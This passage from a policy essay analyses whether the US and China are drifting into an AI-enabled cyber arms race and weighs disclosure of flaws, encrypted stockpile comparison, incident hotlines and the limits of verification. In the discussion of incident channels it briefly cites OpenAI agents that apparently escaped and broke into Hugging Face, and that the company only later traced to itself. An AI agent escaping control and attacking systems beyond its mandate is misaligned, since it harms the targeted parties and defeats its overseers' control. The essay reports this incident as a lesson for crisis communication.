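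The clearest documented reaction to a rival is the White House's decision to shorten the time the US government may spend examining new AI models. A draft of June's executive order allowed up to 90 days, according to The Next Web. The White House withdrew that draft in May because it feared falling behind China, and the final order allows up to 30 days. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts this kind of choice when rivals think they are close, although one decision can't confirm the model.

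### The case against the arms race account

The United States and China could each be building offensive AI for reasons of their own. Smith mentions scholars who argue that domestic interests, not action and reaction between rivals, explain arms purchases. The test would be whether a country slows down when its rival does. If China's offensive work grew just as fast after an American cut as before it, China would not have been reacting to the work that was cut. Nobody outside the two governments has the figures for this test.

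Much defensive work would happen even without a rival state. A hospital needs patches and backups to protect itself against criminals, and these measures give neither Washington nor Beijing a reason for alarm.

A race is also less likely if falling behind isn't disastrous. Jervis argues that states that can survive a surprise attack can safely wait and see what others do. So far, cyberattacks have seldom been disastrous in war. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that Ukraine recovered quickly from Russian cyberattacks on its communications and energy supply at the start of the 2022 invasion. In the cases they describe, cyberattacks affected the battlefield only when the attacker was already much stronger.

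Bahrami and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to change this, because attackers may be able to cause damage faster than victims can repair it. This has not yet happened in any of the wars they describe, and the two lead authors work for Dreadnode and Cisco, which sell security products. But if governments share their expectation, they may start an arms race before anyone knows whether the expectation is correct.

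Others expect AI to favour defence in the long run. If defenders can soon find every flaw in a program, as Bobby Holley of Mozilla hopes, stockpiles will shrink and rivals will have less to fear from each other's search tools. The earlier calculation of what happens when both sides search harder partly supports him, but only if users install nearly every patch in time.

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. For example, defenders can design and monitor their own networks, while attackers choose when to strike and may need only one success. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so no single answer covers the whole field. Even if Holley is right about well-maintained browsers, old hospital equipment may stay vulnerable for decades. In the years before defenders catch up, states will act on what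 they believe about the balance between attack and defence, as Europe's leaders did in 1914.

### What could slow a race

Reporting and patching flaws is the most direct way to avoid the security dilemma, because a patch protects the rival too. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, a forum summary of Buchanan's book, lists disclosing zero-days among the ways a state can show that it wants stability. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* explains that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that its motives are peaceful. A state that reports a flaw gives up a weapon, but it also makes its own phones and hospitals safer.

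Rivals could start by reporting the flaws that both hold. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to compare their stockpiles in encrypted form. The states would learn only which flaws appear in more than one stockpile, and could then agree to report those. In the example from the stockpiling game, both would gain, because a flaw that both hold is worth −0.2 to each and a patched one is worth 0. The more often AI leads rivals to the same flaws, the more flaws they could remove this way. A state could still leave its best flaws out of the comparison, but it would have little reason to withhold one that it expects the other side to have.

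An incident channel addresses a different danger, that a state mistakes an accident for an attack. Axios reported that the United States announced such a channel for AI, along with a continuing dialogue, on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face in July, Washington could have used such a channel to tell Beijing that no government had ordered the attack. But OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, so Washington would have had no explanation to give during that week. Once Washington did explain, Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

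An older channel, the direct link for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia set up in 2013, had a modest record. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interfering in the presidential election, after Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. Moscow received the warning but did not change its plans.

States can also agree to leave certain targets alone. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, recommended that states not damage other countries' critical infrastructure during peacetime. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. When a state breaks a promise by causing a blackout, others can at least see the damage. Preparations like Volt Typhoon's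 are harder to see, and a promise not to attack the grid doesn't stop states from making them.

Also in 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that attacks by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014, so the agreement may have confirmed a change that was already under way. Similarly, fewer incidents in 2027 would be weak evidence that the new AI channel worked if incidents were already becoming rarer before it opened.

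### Why verification is hard

Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them. But if they examined an exploit closely enough to confirm that it worked, they would learn which flaw it used, and their own government could patch it. Destroying an exploit in front of witnesses would prove little, because the owner may have kept a copy.

Limits on models have similar weaknesses. If a state promised to use a model only to find flaws so it could fix them, inspectors would have to see what the model found and what the state did with it. That might require the state to open some of its most secret networks to a rival, which could use the visit to spy.

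A state could publish hashes, as Anthropic does, to prove that it knew of a particular flaw, but not that it has no others. The published figures on the American review process can't rule out other flaws either, because they omit the ones the government kept.

Narrower claims are easier to check. A software maker can confirm that it received a report, and anyone can see the patch. Independent testers can establish that a model has at least a certain level of skill, but they can't rule out that someone else could get more out of it. A government could publish the number of flaws it keeps secret and let its own legislature audit the count. Rivals wouldn't fully trust the figure, but it could still improve their estimates. In the example from Richardson's equations, reducing both sides' overestimates from 80% to 50% would cut the level of arms from 10 to 4.
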